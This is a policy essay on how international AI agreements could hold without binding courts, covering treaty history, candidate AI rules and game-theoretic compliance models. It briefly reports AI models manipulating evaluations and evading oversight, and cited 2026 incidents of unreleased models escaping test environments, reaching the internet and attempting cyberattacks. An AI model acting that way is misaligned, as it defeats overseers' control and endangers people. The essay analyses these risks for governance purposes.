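# Designing international AI agreements that hold up when major powers reject outside adjudication

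## Why major powers refuse international courts, and what treaties rely on instead

International agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are treaties or looser arrangements in which states promise each other to limit, disclose or supervise work on the most capable AI systems. Any such agreement depends most on the United States and China, where most of the companies that build those systems are based. Russia has a much smaller AI industry, but it holds a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and has been a party to most of the arms-control treaties that AI negotiators would borrow from.

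An international AI agreement needs a way to deal with violations. Within a country, a judge usually does this, and the accused party cannot refuse. States, however, can very often refuse adjudication, which is a binding decision by a court or by an arbitral tribunal (a panel that hears a single case). The United States, China and Russia have all done so when the matter was important to them. What a treaty designer can propose on AI depends on how far that refusal goes and what has held treaties together despite it.

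### How a court gets a case

The International Court of Justice in The Hague is the principal court of the United Nations and hears disputes between states. It can decide a case only if the states on both sides have consented to its jurisdiction. A handbook from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs lists three ways to consent. Two states can conclude a special agreement that sends an existing dispute to the Court. They can join a treaty with a clause that lets any party bring disputes about that treaty to the Court. Or a state can file a general declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, accepting the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has filed one.

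A government that signs a special agreement already knows what the dispute is, while one that accepts a treaty clause or files a declaration commits itself years before it knows who will sue it, or why. Most of the Court's cases rest on this advance consent. Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, counted 150 contentious cases up to December 2019, of which 18 came by special agreement and 111 rested on consent the defendant had given earlier. Among those 111, the applicant invoked a clause in a treaty on a specific subject in 59 cases, a general declaration in 53, and a treaty devoted to settling disputes in 30, with some applicants invoking more than one. Whether an AI agreement includes a clause accepting the Court's jurisdiction would therefore probably matter more than the parties' general attitude to the Court.

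States accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice by filing declarations. This system was a compromise between small and middle powers, which wanted the Court to have authority over every state, and the leading powers, which did not. In 1934, declarations bound 42 of the 49 states that belonged to the Court's predecessor. Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought the current number to 75, or about 39 per cent of UN members, according to *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026). The official UN register, *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, lists only one permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration in force.

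| Permanent member | General declaration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | In force | London rewrote its terms in 2017 |
| France | None since 1974 | Paris ended it after the Court ordered interim measures in a case over French nuclear tests in the Pacific |
| United States | None since the mid-1980s | Washington accepted in August 1946 and gave notice of termination on 7 October 1985 |
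| China | None | In 1972 the People's Republic disowned the declaration that the Republic of China had filed in 1946 |
| Russia | None | Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever filed one |

Britain's legal adviser, Sally Langrish, presented its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction as a mark of support for the Court in a speech to the UN General Assembly (*United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court of Justice*). But after the Marshall Islands sued it over nuclear disarmament, Britain excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent and join the case. These are the disputes that most resemble one over dangerous AI. Canada limited its acceptance less directly in August 2023. Its new declaration requires a state to give six months' written notice before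 suing, while Canada can change its own terms with immediate effect. Canada could therefore receive the notice, exclude the dispute and never have to appear. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) calls this an effective withdrawal.

### Three refusals and their aftermath

Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice on 9 April 1984 for mining its harbours and arming the contra rebels. Three days earlier, the United States had told the UN that its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states. But the declaration required six months' notice of termination, and in November 1984 the Court held the United States to that requirement and took the case. The United States withdrew from the proceedings in January 1985 and ended its declaration that October. On 27 June 1986 the Court found that the United States had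 used force unlawfully, had intervened in Nicaragua's affairs and owed compensation. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to enforce the judgment, as the UN Charter allows, but the United States used its veto. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government on better terms with the United States dropped the claim, and the United States never paid compensation under the judgment.

China refused to take part in arbitration under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires its parties to accept binding settlement of disputes but lets them exclude certain subjects. In 2006 China excluded maritime boundaries, historic titles and military activities. When the Philippines began arbitration in January 2013, it therefore avoided asking who owned the islands of the South China Sea or where the boundary ran. It asked instead what rights to the surrounding waters the Convention could give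 any state. China argued that the case was really about sovereignty and boundaries, and stayed away. On 12 July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to the resources inside its "nine-dash line" and had violated Philippine rights. China declared the award null and void and kept its artificial islands. The award still gained some diplomatic influence. In 2020 the United States, which has never joined the Convention, aligned its position on China's maritime claims with the award.

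The Russian case began in September 2013, when Russian security forces seized the Greenpeace ship Arctic Sunrise after a protest at an oil rig. *Settlement of the Dispute concerning the Arctic Sunrise* (Oude Elferink, 2019) recounts the case through to its end. The Netherlands, whose flag the ship flew, started arbitration under the same Convention. Russia took no part, denying that the tribunal had jurisdiction, although the Convention leaves that question to the tribunal. It also ignored an order from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to release the ship and crew, but it freed the crew in December 2013 under an amnesty for the anniversary of the Russian constitution and let the ship go in June 2014. The arbitral tribunal ruled against Russia in 2015 and awarded the Netherlands €5.4 million in July 2017. According to a release from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which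 administered the case, this included about €1.7 million for damage to the ship and €600,000 for non-material harm.

Russia rejected the award and was still complaining about the arbitration in April 2018. In May 2019 the two governments announced a settlement under which Russia would pay about €2.7 million, according to RFE/RL's *Russia, Netherlands Reach Settlement Over Seized Greenpeace Ship*. That is half of the award. The details are confidential, and both governments reserved their legal positions. Still, their joint statement closely follows the award on when a coastal state may act against protesters at sea, including that the state should tolerate some nuisance. So Russia conceded much of the award's substance while denying that it was bound by it.

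Nobody could enforce the decision in any of the three cases. The outcomes seem to have differed because some states had less to give up than others. Russia gave up little by paying a few million euros and accepting agreed wording, and the settlement came with a plan for joint Arctic research. Complying with the South China Sea award would have required China to give up control over waters that it treats as its own. Limits on advanced AI look much more like the Chinese case than the Russian one.

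### Where the refusal stops

All three states have nevertheless gone before international judges when the terms suited them. The United States sued Iran in 1979 over the hostages in its Tehran embassy, relying on treaty clauses. Germany, Mexico and Iran later used such clauses to sue the United States. Vermeer and Akande relate that Washington responded by leaving the protocol behind the German and Mexican cases after losing both, and by ending two more agreements in 2018 after an interim order in favour of Iran and a new suit by Palestine. In 1989 the Soviet Union dropped its objections to the Court's jurisdiction under six human-rights treaties. Georgia and Ukraine both sued Russia under one of them, the convention against racial discrimination, and Russia appeared in court to argue its case. Russia was also subject to the European Court of Human Rights until 2022.

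Vermeer and Akande point out that the agreements these states left were mostly bilateral or dealt only with disputes, so the states gave up little by leaving. A court clause inside a major treaty is harder to escape, because a state can shed the clause only by giving up the whole treaty. That also makes such a clause dangerous in an AI treaty, since a great power that lost a case could leave the court only by abandoning the limits on AI as well.

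Major powers have accepted outside adjudication most fully at the World Trade Organization (WTO). A member can take another before a panel without its consent, and the panel's report becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, opposes it. A loser that does not comply can face authorised trade retaliation. The United States and China have used this system against each other and against other members, and have changed policies because of it. For instance, after a case that South Korea won, the United States revoked its anti-dumping duties on Korean washing machines in 2019. It has been slower to act in other cases, and in April 2026 it was still filing status reports on a steel case it lost to Japan in 2001.

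But the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, has had too few members to hear a new appeal since December 2019. Filling a vacancy requires the agreement of all WTO members, and the first Trump administration blocked every appointment. The Biden administration kept the block in place, as Howse explains in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Colombia proposed on 24 November 2026, for the 102nd time and on behalf of 132 members, to begin filling the vacancies. The United States again declined, and the block continues.

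This lets any loser keep a panel's report from taking effect by appealing to a body that has no members. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed a ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act this way in February 2026. A group of members that includes China has set up an interim arrangement for appeals among themselves, and the first-level panels still work. Since a panel reported in July 2026 on China's case against Türkiye over electric vehicles, the two have repeatedly asked for more time to negotiate before the report comes up for adoption. The narrow lesson for an AI treaty is that if appointments to a body need unanimity, a single party can shut it down without leaving the treaty.

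China has put its diplomatic effort into mediation, in which a third party helps the disputants reach a settlement but cannot impose one. In May 2025, China and 32 other states signed the convention that founded the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) in Hong Kong. According to JURIST's *China establishes international mediation organization for alternative dispute resolution*, IOMed is meant as an alternative to bodies such as the International Court of Justice. It began full operations in October 2025. China is the only permanent member of the Security Council among the 19 contracting states listed in IOMed's *Basic Documents*.

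Membership of the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) carries few obligations. Under the convention's preamble, in the text published by the National Assembly of Serbia, joining creates no duty to submit any particular dispute. IOMed's *Scope of Cases* adds that a state may exclude whole categories, such as territory, or anything else it considers unsuitable. Venezuela, Myanmar and Cuba have excluded sovereignty disputes, and China has excluded its own disputes under the WTO. The only settlement IOMed has described was in a maritime dispute between a company from China and one from Singapore. Its anniversary release, in LiveNews.co.nz's *International Organization for Mediation Hosts First Anniversary Celebration* (2026), mentions several further cases but no dispute between two governments. It is therefore unknown whether IOMed could handle a dispute between major powers, though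 a mediator that cannot issue rulings is at least a kind of third party that Beijing has said it wants.

### The reasons, and a reply

The United States objects mostly to judges making law. The Office of the US Trade Representative argued in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that WTO dispute settlement had added to what members agreed, and that limits on it protect US sovereignty by keeping the country free of rules Congress has not approved. In 1985 the State Department also complained that the system was lopsided, since fewer than a third of states accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and the Soviet Union never had. China objected to the South China Sea tribunal because it had never consented to arbitrate sovereignty and because it and the Philippines had agreed to negotiate. Russia maintained that the Dutch tribunal had no jurisdiction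 and that the seizure had been lawful.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, gives further reasons specific to AI. The United States hosts many of the leading companies and can regulate them at home if it wishes, so it has little incentive to accept outside constraints. China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. Chatham House concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries at present. The American obstacle is a policy choice that Washington could change, while the Chinese one is partly technical and would weaken if inspectors could verify compliance without seeing confidential information.

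There is a serious argument that major powers can gain from accepting outside courts. A state too strong to punish struggles to make promises that others believe. If it lets an independent judge decide whether it has cheated, cheating becomes more damaging to it, and its partners will offer more in return for its promises. The legal scholars Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter defended this view in 2005 against Eric Posner and John Yoo, who held that tribunals work best when they depend on the states that use them, and that states abandon independent ones. In trade the evidence is mixed, since the WTO made the major powers' promises more credible for two decades before the United States disabled its Appellate Body. In security the evidence favours Posner and Yoo. France withdrew its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction after the nuclear tests case,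 the United States did the same after the Nicaragua case, and China never appeared before the South China Sea tribunal.

A compulsory court clause would be more likely to keep the United States, China and Russia out of an AI treaty than to make their promises credible. But Helfer and Slaughter identify a real need. Someone has to distinguish honest misunderstandings from deception, and innocent states need a way to clear their names.

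### What holds a treaty together without a judge

The oldest device is reciprocity, in which each state keeps its promise because the others will stop keeping theirs if it does not. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties formalizes this. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it to terminate the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

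Under Article 60, when one party materially breaches a treaty with many parties, the others may unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either for the offender alone or for everyone. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If one party's material breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may suspend its own performance altogether. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and a treaty limiting AI development would be a natural candidate too. Drafters can settle the point in the treaty itself, because its own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60.

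In practice, each state judges for itself whether a material breach has occurred, and risks being wrong. Under the Convention, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties and normally wait three months for objections. If one of them objects, they must seek a solution by peaceful means of their choice. The Convention provides for the International Court of Justice only in disputes over peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty may override, and China and the Soviet Union both refused even that when they joined. The United States has signed but not ratified the Convention, and France has not joined it, but the Court has treated Article 60 as largely a statement of customary law, which binds them as well.

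A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer comply. The standard account is in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The wronged state must first call on the other to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The measure must be proportionate to the injury, must be reversible as far as possible, and must end when the wrongdoer complies. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. An arbitral tribunal accepted such a measure in 1978, after the United States had moved to stop some Air France flights to Los Angeles because France had blocked a Pan Am service to Paris.

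This distinction matters for AI. Suppose two states agree to keep the training of new models below some amount of computing, and one of them secretly exceeds it. Article 60 allows the other to drop its own limit, but then both states would be racing. A countermeasure allows it to keep the limit and withhold something else it owes, such as landing rights, until the cheating stops. When a limit protects everyone, a state that retaliates by abandoning it also harms itself, which makes pressure in another field attractive. The Commission's articles do not settle whether a state that has suffered no particular injury may take countermeasures on behalf of the group. Drafters would have to address this, because a breach of an AI treaty might endanger all the parties without injuring any one of them in particular.

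Two other sanctions, loss of reputation and exclusion from shared benefits, need no legal form. A state that breaks its word may find the next agreement harder to get, or get it on worse terms. This effect is hard to measure, and it does not always spread from one subject to another: governments went on signing treaties with the United States after 1986. Exclusion is more tangible. A club is a group of states that shares a benefit only among its members, and a member that cheats can lose that benefit. This works only if the cheat cannot easily make the benefit itself or buy it elsewhere, and if the remaining members agree that it cheated.

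The only binding international treaty devoted to AI does not rely on a court. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed that day. Under Article 29, parties are to settle disputes over the convention by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including through the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the convention's members that is meant to help them reach a friendly settlement. The Council's older convention on cybercrime names arbitration and the International Court of Justice as options the parties might agree on. The AI convention names neither, even though it excludes national defence and does not oblige parties to apply it to activities protecting their national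 security. China and Russia did not take part in the negotiations.

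## Choosing rules that states have reason to keep

When no court can rule on breaches of a treaty, the parties have to detect and respond to them themselves, and the choice of rule can make this easy or nearly impossible. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear explosions but could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell an underground blast from an earthquake. So they banned explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory, and left underground ones legal. In 1972 the first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers instead of missiles, because satellites could count silos and submarines but not missiles in a warehouse. In both cases the parties regulated something close to what worried them because they could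 check it.

### Four tests for a rule

States are most likely to keep a rule without outside adjudication when other parties can detect a breach, the breach harms at least one of them, the harmed party can respond in kind, and the harm can still be undone when the breach is discovered.

The main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was that violations were hard to detect. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded a secret weapons programme, which a defector described to Britain in 1989 and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The Convention provided for no inspections, and a laboratory that makes weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. Human-rights treaties are weak for a different reason. A government that abuses its own citizens seldom injures another state, and no other state would retaliate by abusing its own citizens.

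The ban on poison gas shows how the threat of retaliation in kind can help a rule hold. Many states joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of gas in war, on condition that it would stop binding them towards an enemy that used gas first. Germany and Britain both held large stocks in the Second World War, but neither used them on the other's troops, probably partly because they feared retaliation. North Korea is the standard example of harm that nobody can undo. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, and no penalty since then has removed its knowledge of how to build one.

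AI agreements face a version of the North Korean problem. A state that discovers an illegal model can demand its deletion, but because a trained model is a file, the offender cannot easily prove that no copy survives.

### Six candidate rules for AI

Negotiators could choose among several rules. A cap on training compute limits how much computing a developer may use to train one model. A notice rule requires each state to tell the others before a large training run begins. States could also require tests before a company releases a model, or a waiting period before a company uses a new, stronger model to help build the next one. They could promise that humans will keep control of certain military decisions, or agree that everyone must slow down if certain warning signs appear. The table applies the four tests to each rule.

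| Rule | Can others see a breach? | Does a breach hurt another party? | Can that party answer in kind? | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Not reliably today; perhaps after years of work on verification | Yes, the cheat gains a lead | Yes, but then both race | Hardly, since copies of the model may survive |
| Notice of large runs | Only if another state finds the run by other means | A little: it loses warning time | Yes, at once and cheaply | Largely, if the notice comes before the run ends |
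| Testing before release | The release is public, but the quality of the tests is not | Yes, if the model enables attacks abroad | Poorly, since releasing an untested model endangers the state that does it | Yes for a model that the company hosts, no for one whose weights anyone can download |
| Waiting period before a stronger model helps build the next | Hardly, because the breach happens inside a company | Yes, and the lead may compound | Yes, by skipping its own wait | No, since the next model keeps the gain |
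| Human control of military decisions | Hardly, because operators can change software in minutes | Yes, perhaps gravely | Yes, at the cost of more accidents for both | Yes, until a machine's decision kills someone |
| Brakes tied to agreed warning signs | Depends on the sign | Yes | Yes, by releasing its own brake | Better than with a cap, if the sign appears early |

None of the six rules passes every test. The duty of notice comes closest, but it also restrains states least. The 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to announce long-range missile launches to each other is a good precedent. Russia promised to keep announcing launches when it suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in February 2023.

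A compute cap restrains states much more and is correspondingly harder to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss, and that better algorithms will draw far more capability from the same amount of computing. If algorithms do improve that much, a fixed cap would permit stronger models every year even if everybody obeyed it, so the parties would have to agree to lower it repeatedly.

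A waiting period before a new model may help train its successor, by contrast, directly addresses the worry that AI will speed up its own development. But it regulates how a company's staff use a model on a given day, which is hard for outsiders to check. The AI industry has also not settled what a slower pace would mean. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists capability thresholds, the allocation of computing power, and the split of resources between running current models and developing new ones as possible measures, and calls the science of verification nascent. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. "No model above the threshold helped to train its successor before day 60" is such a claim, but a rival government could check it only with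 access to the company's records.

Testing before release looks easier because governments already want it. China has mandatory registration and testing of models (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds that European, Emirati and other frameworks share the view that someone should test a model for a few grave dangers before release. Rules on reporting accidents are converging too. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, New York requires reports within about 72 hours, and Chinese rules call for rapid reports. But companies owe these duties to their own authorities, and an international rule would need governments to agree to share the results with rivals. A release rule also would not cover models that a company keeps for itself, which is where a secret lead would develop.

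A rule requiring human control of military decisions is politically attractive, and the United States and China already have their Shenzhen understanding on military AI. But of the six rules, this one would be the hardest for the parties to police. Harack and colleagues rate detailed regulation of AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited degree today, and still only to a limited degree after five years of work. Armies will not let a rival examine the software in their weapons, and a single inspection would reveal little about what that software does the following week.

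### Brakes instead of speed limits

The most determined attempt to write a rule that gets around these difficulties comes from Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task force, the international body against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that Washington and Beijing should negotiate when to brake AI development rather than how fast it may advance, because they would never agree on speed. Neither benefits from AI systems that copy themselves, evade oversight, speed up the development of their own successors or help someone cause a biological or cyber catastrophe.

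The two governments would agree in advance on signs that such abilities were getting close. Wagman's examples are a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, sharp gains in dangerous biological or cyber skills, unusual jumps in computing use, and working practices that leave humans less able to see what the systems are doing. If the signs showed a danger approaching faster than the safeguards against it, specified steps of development would slow or pause. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better strategy.

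Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* has a similar idea in its early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels suggesting that a model may be near a red line such as autonomous replication. Under this proposal, developers would have to satisfy domestic authorities that a system will not cross the line. Wagman's list is wider because it also includes computing use and company practices, some of which outsiders could observe without access to a model. Wagman also addresses relations between rivals, pointing out that evaluators placed inside companies do not tell Washington what Beijing is doing.

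An early sign helps with reversibility, since the parties stop before anyone has built the dangerous model, but it is hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently tried to measure the first item on Wagman's list at one company, Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result. Progress was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

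Anthropic's own safety policy contains a threshold of this kind, reached when AI has doubled the pace of progress. In its filing to go public, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If careful observers can disagree about whether a cooperative company has crossed a threshold, two rival governments will too, particularly when one of them would have to stop work. Signs that inspectors can count, such as a jump in computing use, would work better as triggers, even though they measure danger less accurately.

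### When keeping the promise pays

The four tests show roughly which rules states can police. How much policing is enough depends on what a state gains by cheating, what it loses if the deal collapses, and how much it cares about the future. Game theorists combine these factors by modeling a treaty as a repeated game, in which the same states choose again and again whether to comply.

Let R be what a state gets in each period when both sides comply, T what it gets in a period when it cheats without the other side noticing, and P what it gets in each period after the deal has collapsed and both race. The deal is worth making only if R is larger than P, and cheating is tempting only if T is larger than R. The state gives the next period a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, relative to this one. The chance per period that the other side catches the cheating and ends the deal is q.

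A state that cheats for one period gains T − R at once. With probability q it then gets P instead of R in every later period. Its loss is δ(R − P) in the next period, δ²(R − P) in the one after, and so on, which adds up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Complying therefore pays when

q × δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

or, rearranged,

q ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ) × ((T − R)/(R − P)).

If cheating for one period does not benefit a state, neither does cheating for many, because each further period carries the same potential gains and risks. The first factor on the right grows as the state becomes more impatient. The second measures the temptation to cheat relative to the value of the deal.

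If the temptation is three times the value of the deal, so that (T − R)/(R − P) = 3, a state with δ = 0.9 will comply as long as its chance of being caught is at least one third in each period. For a state with δ = 0.7, the required chance is 1.29, which is impossible, so it will cheat even if detection is certain. At this level of temptation, no amount of inspection can deter a state whose δ is below 0.75.

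Inspectors can still change the length of a period, which is the time a cheat has before others can catch it and react. Suppose a state values next year's payoffs at δ = 0.7 of this year's. If the other side can detect and respond every three months instead of every year, the weight on the next quarter is the fourth root of 0.7, or about 0.915, and the required chance of detection falls to about 28 per cent a quarter. The state's patience has not changed, but a cheat now gets three months of advantage instead of twelve. Frequent, mediocre checks may therefore deter cheating better than a thorough annual inspection.

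The deal's value to each party, R − P, matters as much as inspection. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Even if China did sign, it might not comply. If the deal were worth only a quarter as much to China as in the example, and the temptation stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 3 to 12, and compliance would not pay even with δ = 0.9 and certain detection. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to use the threat of throttling China to encourage a mutual deal. If China believes the threat, its P falls, which increases R − P. Sharing some of the deal's benefits with China would also increase R − P, by raising R.

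Domestic politics also affects whether states have reason to keep a rule. An Associated Press and NORC poll, quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), found that 64 per cent of American adults think AI is developing too fast, so an American government might win some votes by keeping a limit. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" in September 2026, but Leicht and Singer think this position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

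Sources disagree about how high q could go. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with digital monitoring, physical access to data centres and the right to question staff could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That is plausible given such access, but no rival government now has it in either country. For a treaty signed soon, it is safer to start from Harack and colleagues' judgement that rules on computation are unverifiable today.

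### If a short lead could be decisive

The basic condition assumes that the game continues after a state cheats. The cheat gets T until the other side catches up, and then both get P. This describes most Cold War violations fairly well, because a few hundred extra missiles did not let either side disarm the other. Many people expect AI to be different. An essay in Lawfare describes participants in the AI race as believing that the winner may gain unassailable military dominance and that a country in second place could face annihilation if war broke out. The essay calls the race misguided, but governments that hold this belief will act on it.

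To include it, let w be the chance per period that secret cheating yields a lead nobody can reverse, and W what the winner then gets in every later period. The condition becomes

q ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ) × ((T − R)/(R − P)) + w × ((W − R)/(R − P)).

Suppose the patient state from before, with δ = 0.9 and a ratio of 3, would gain ten times as much by winning outright as it would lose if the deal collapsed, so that (W − R)/(R − P) = 10. If each period of cheating carries a 5 per cent chance of outright victory, the required chance of detection rises from one third to about 83 per cent. If the chance of victory is 7 per cent, the required chance of detection exceeds 100 per cent and the deal cannot hold. Patience does not reduce the added term, because a state that cares more about the distant future also cares more about dominating it.

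How large w is depends on how fast a secret programme would pull ahead. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's assessment of Anthropic from the same month allows a rough calculation. If one state froze its development and the other continued in secret at twice the earlier pace, a treaty with annual inspections would let the cheating state gain about two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace between inspections. Across METR's range, the gain would be 1.3 to 3 years' worth. METR also tracks models' time horizons and how long these take to double. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the hours a skilled human would need, that it completes half the time.

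Some forecasters expect the pace of AI progress to rise. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think it likely that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would prefer a staff of only AI researchers to the best human team without AI. Cotra calculates that, if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. If either forecast is right, a lead of a few months could grow by itself, and the second term of the formula would dominate the first.

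*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI does at work. It compares extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long at a success rate of 80 per cent, with the gap widening. A separate reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried. For treaty design the doubling time matters more than the level, because it determines how quickly a hidden lead grows. Naam's evidence that growth is slower in real work is therefore the more important part of the objection, and it gives some reason to think w is smaller than the benchmark suggests. But a government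 deciding whether to cheat, or whether its rival is cheating, will act on its own guess, which is likely to be influenced by the alarming figures in circulation.

Fear can also hold a deal together. If a government believes that an uncontrolled race might end in disaster for everyone, including the winner, then P is very low and R − P is large. Doubling R − P in the last example halves the required detection from 83 to about 42 per cent. A shared fear of losing control therefore stabilises the treaty, but a shared belief that somebody can win undermines it, and the same person often holds both beliefs. The best feature of Wagman's proposal is that it focuses on the shared fear, but it also concentrates the temptation to cheat at the moment a warning sign appears. States would find a brake easy to accept because it restricts nothing until then. Once the sign appeared, AI would be close to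 a great advance and a secret lead would be worth more than ever, so the condition has to hold at that moment rather than on average over the life of the treaty.

### False alarms

So far an honest state has been safe. In practice, inspectors make mistakes and rivals suspect each other. Let f be the chance per period that the other side wrongly blames an honest state and ends the deal. Either way a state will get at least P for ever, so only what it gets above P matters. An honest state gets R − P per period for as long as the deal survives, worth (R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − f)) in total, while a cheat gets T − P for as long as it escapes, worth (T − P)/(1 − δ(1 − q)). Comparing the two, and writing k for (T − R)/(R − P), gives

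q ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ) × k + (1 + k) × f.

With k = 3 and δ = 0.9, the required chance of catching a cheat is one third plus four times the chance of a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, the required chance is 53 per cent, and a treaty that everybody obeys will still collapse after 20 periods on average. If the false-alarm rate exceeds one in six, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because an honest state expects to lose the deal to a false alarm and does better by cheating while it lasts.

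Many AI accidents will look deliberate. Goldstein and Salib describe several incidents in 2026 in which powerful, unreleased models broke out of their test environments inside companies, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks, all without being ordered to. A foreign government targeted by such an attack would have to guess whether it was an accident, a breach or a hostile act, and its own intelligence might not settle the question.

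The injured state can limit the damage from mistakes by suspending the deal for a fixed time instead of ending it for good. Suspension is a weaker deterrent, so it requires better inspection. With the same temptation and patience, and leaving false alarms aside, deterrence requires a 33 per cent chance of detection if the deal ends for good, 51 per cent if it is suspended for ten periods, and 81 per cent if it is suspended for five. A three-period suspension fails to deter even if detection is certain. A treaty that cannot yet offer good inspection therefore has to choose between short suspensions, which deter too little, and harsher responses, which could end the deal over a mistake.

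### Whether high compliance is good news

The formula treats every state as a potential cheat that weighs its chances of getting away with it. An influential group of scholars thinks this misdescribes how treaties work. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties because governments negotiate agreements that suit their interests, reopening every decision takes too much time and effort, and officials feel bound by rules they have accepted. When states fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and changes that take longer than the treaty allowed. Threats do little to fix these problems, so Chayes and Chayes recommended a managerial approach based on reporting, clarification of unclear terms, technical help and steady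 persuasion.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance is high but argued that this is largely because most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. A deeper agreement, meaning one that makes states depart further from what they would otherwise do, also gives them more to gain from cheating. Deep agreements therefore need enforcement, and high compliance with shallow ones does not show whether deep ones could survive without it.

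A small example shows why deeper limits need better detection. Let x measure how much each state gives up under a limit, and suppose that it gains x from the other's restraint and loses x² through its own. The deal is then worth x − x² to each state, and cheating saves it x². The ratio of the gain from cheating to the value of the deal is x/(1 − x). With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a shallow limit of x = 0.1 needs a detection chance of only about 1 per cent. A limit of x = 0.5, which gives each state the most, needs 11 per cent. The deeper limit is less than three times as valuable but requires nine times the chance of detection.

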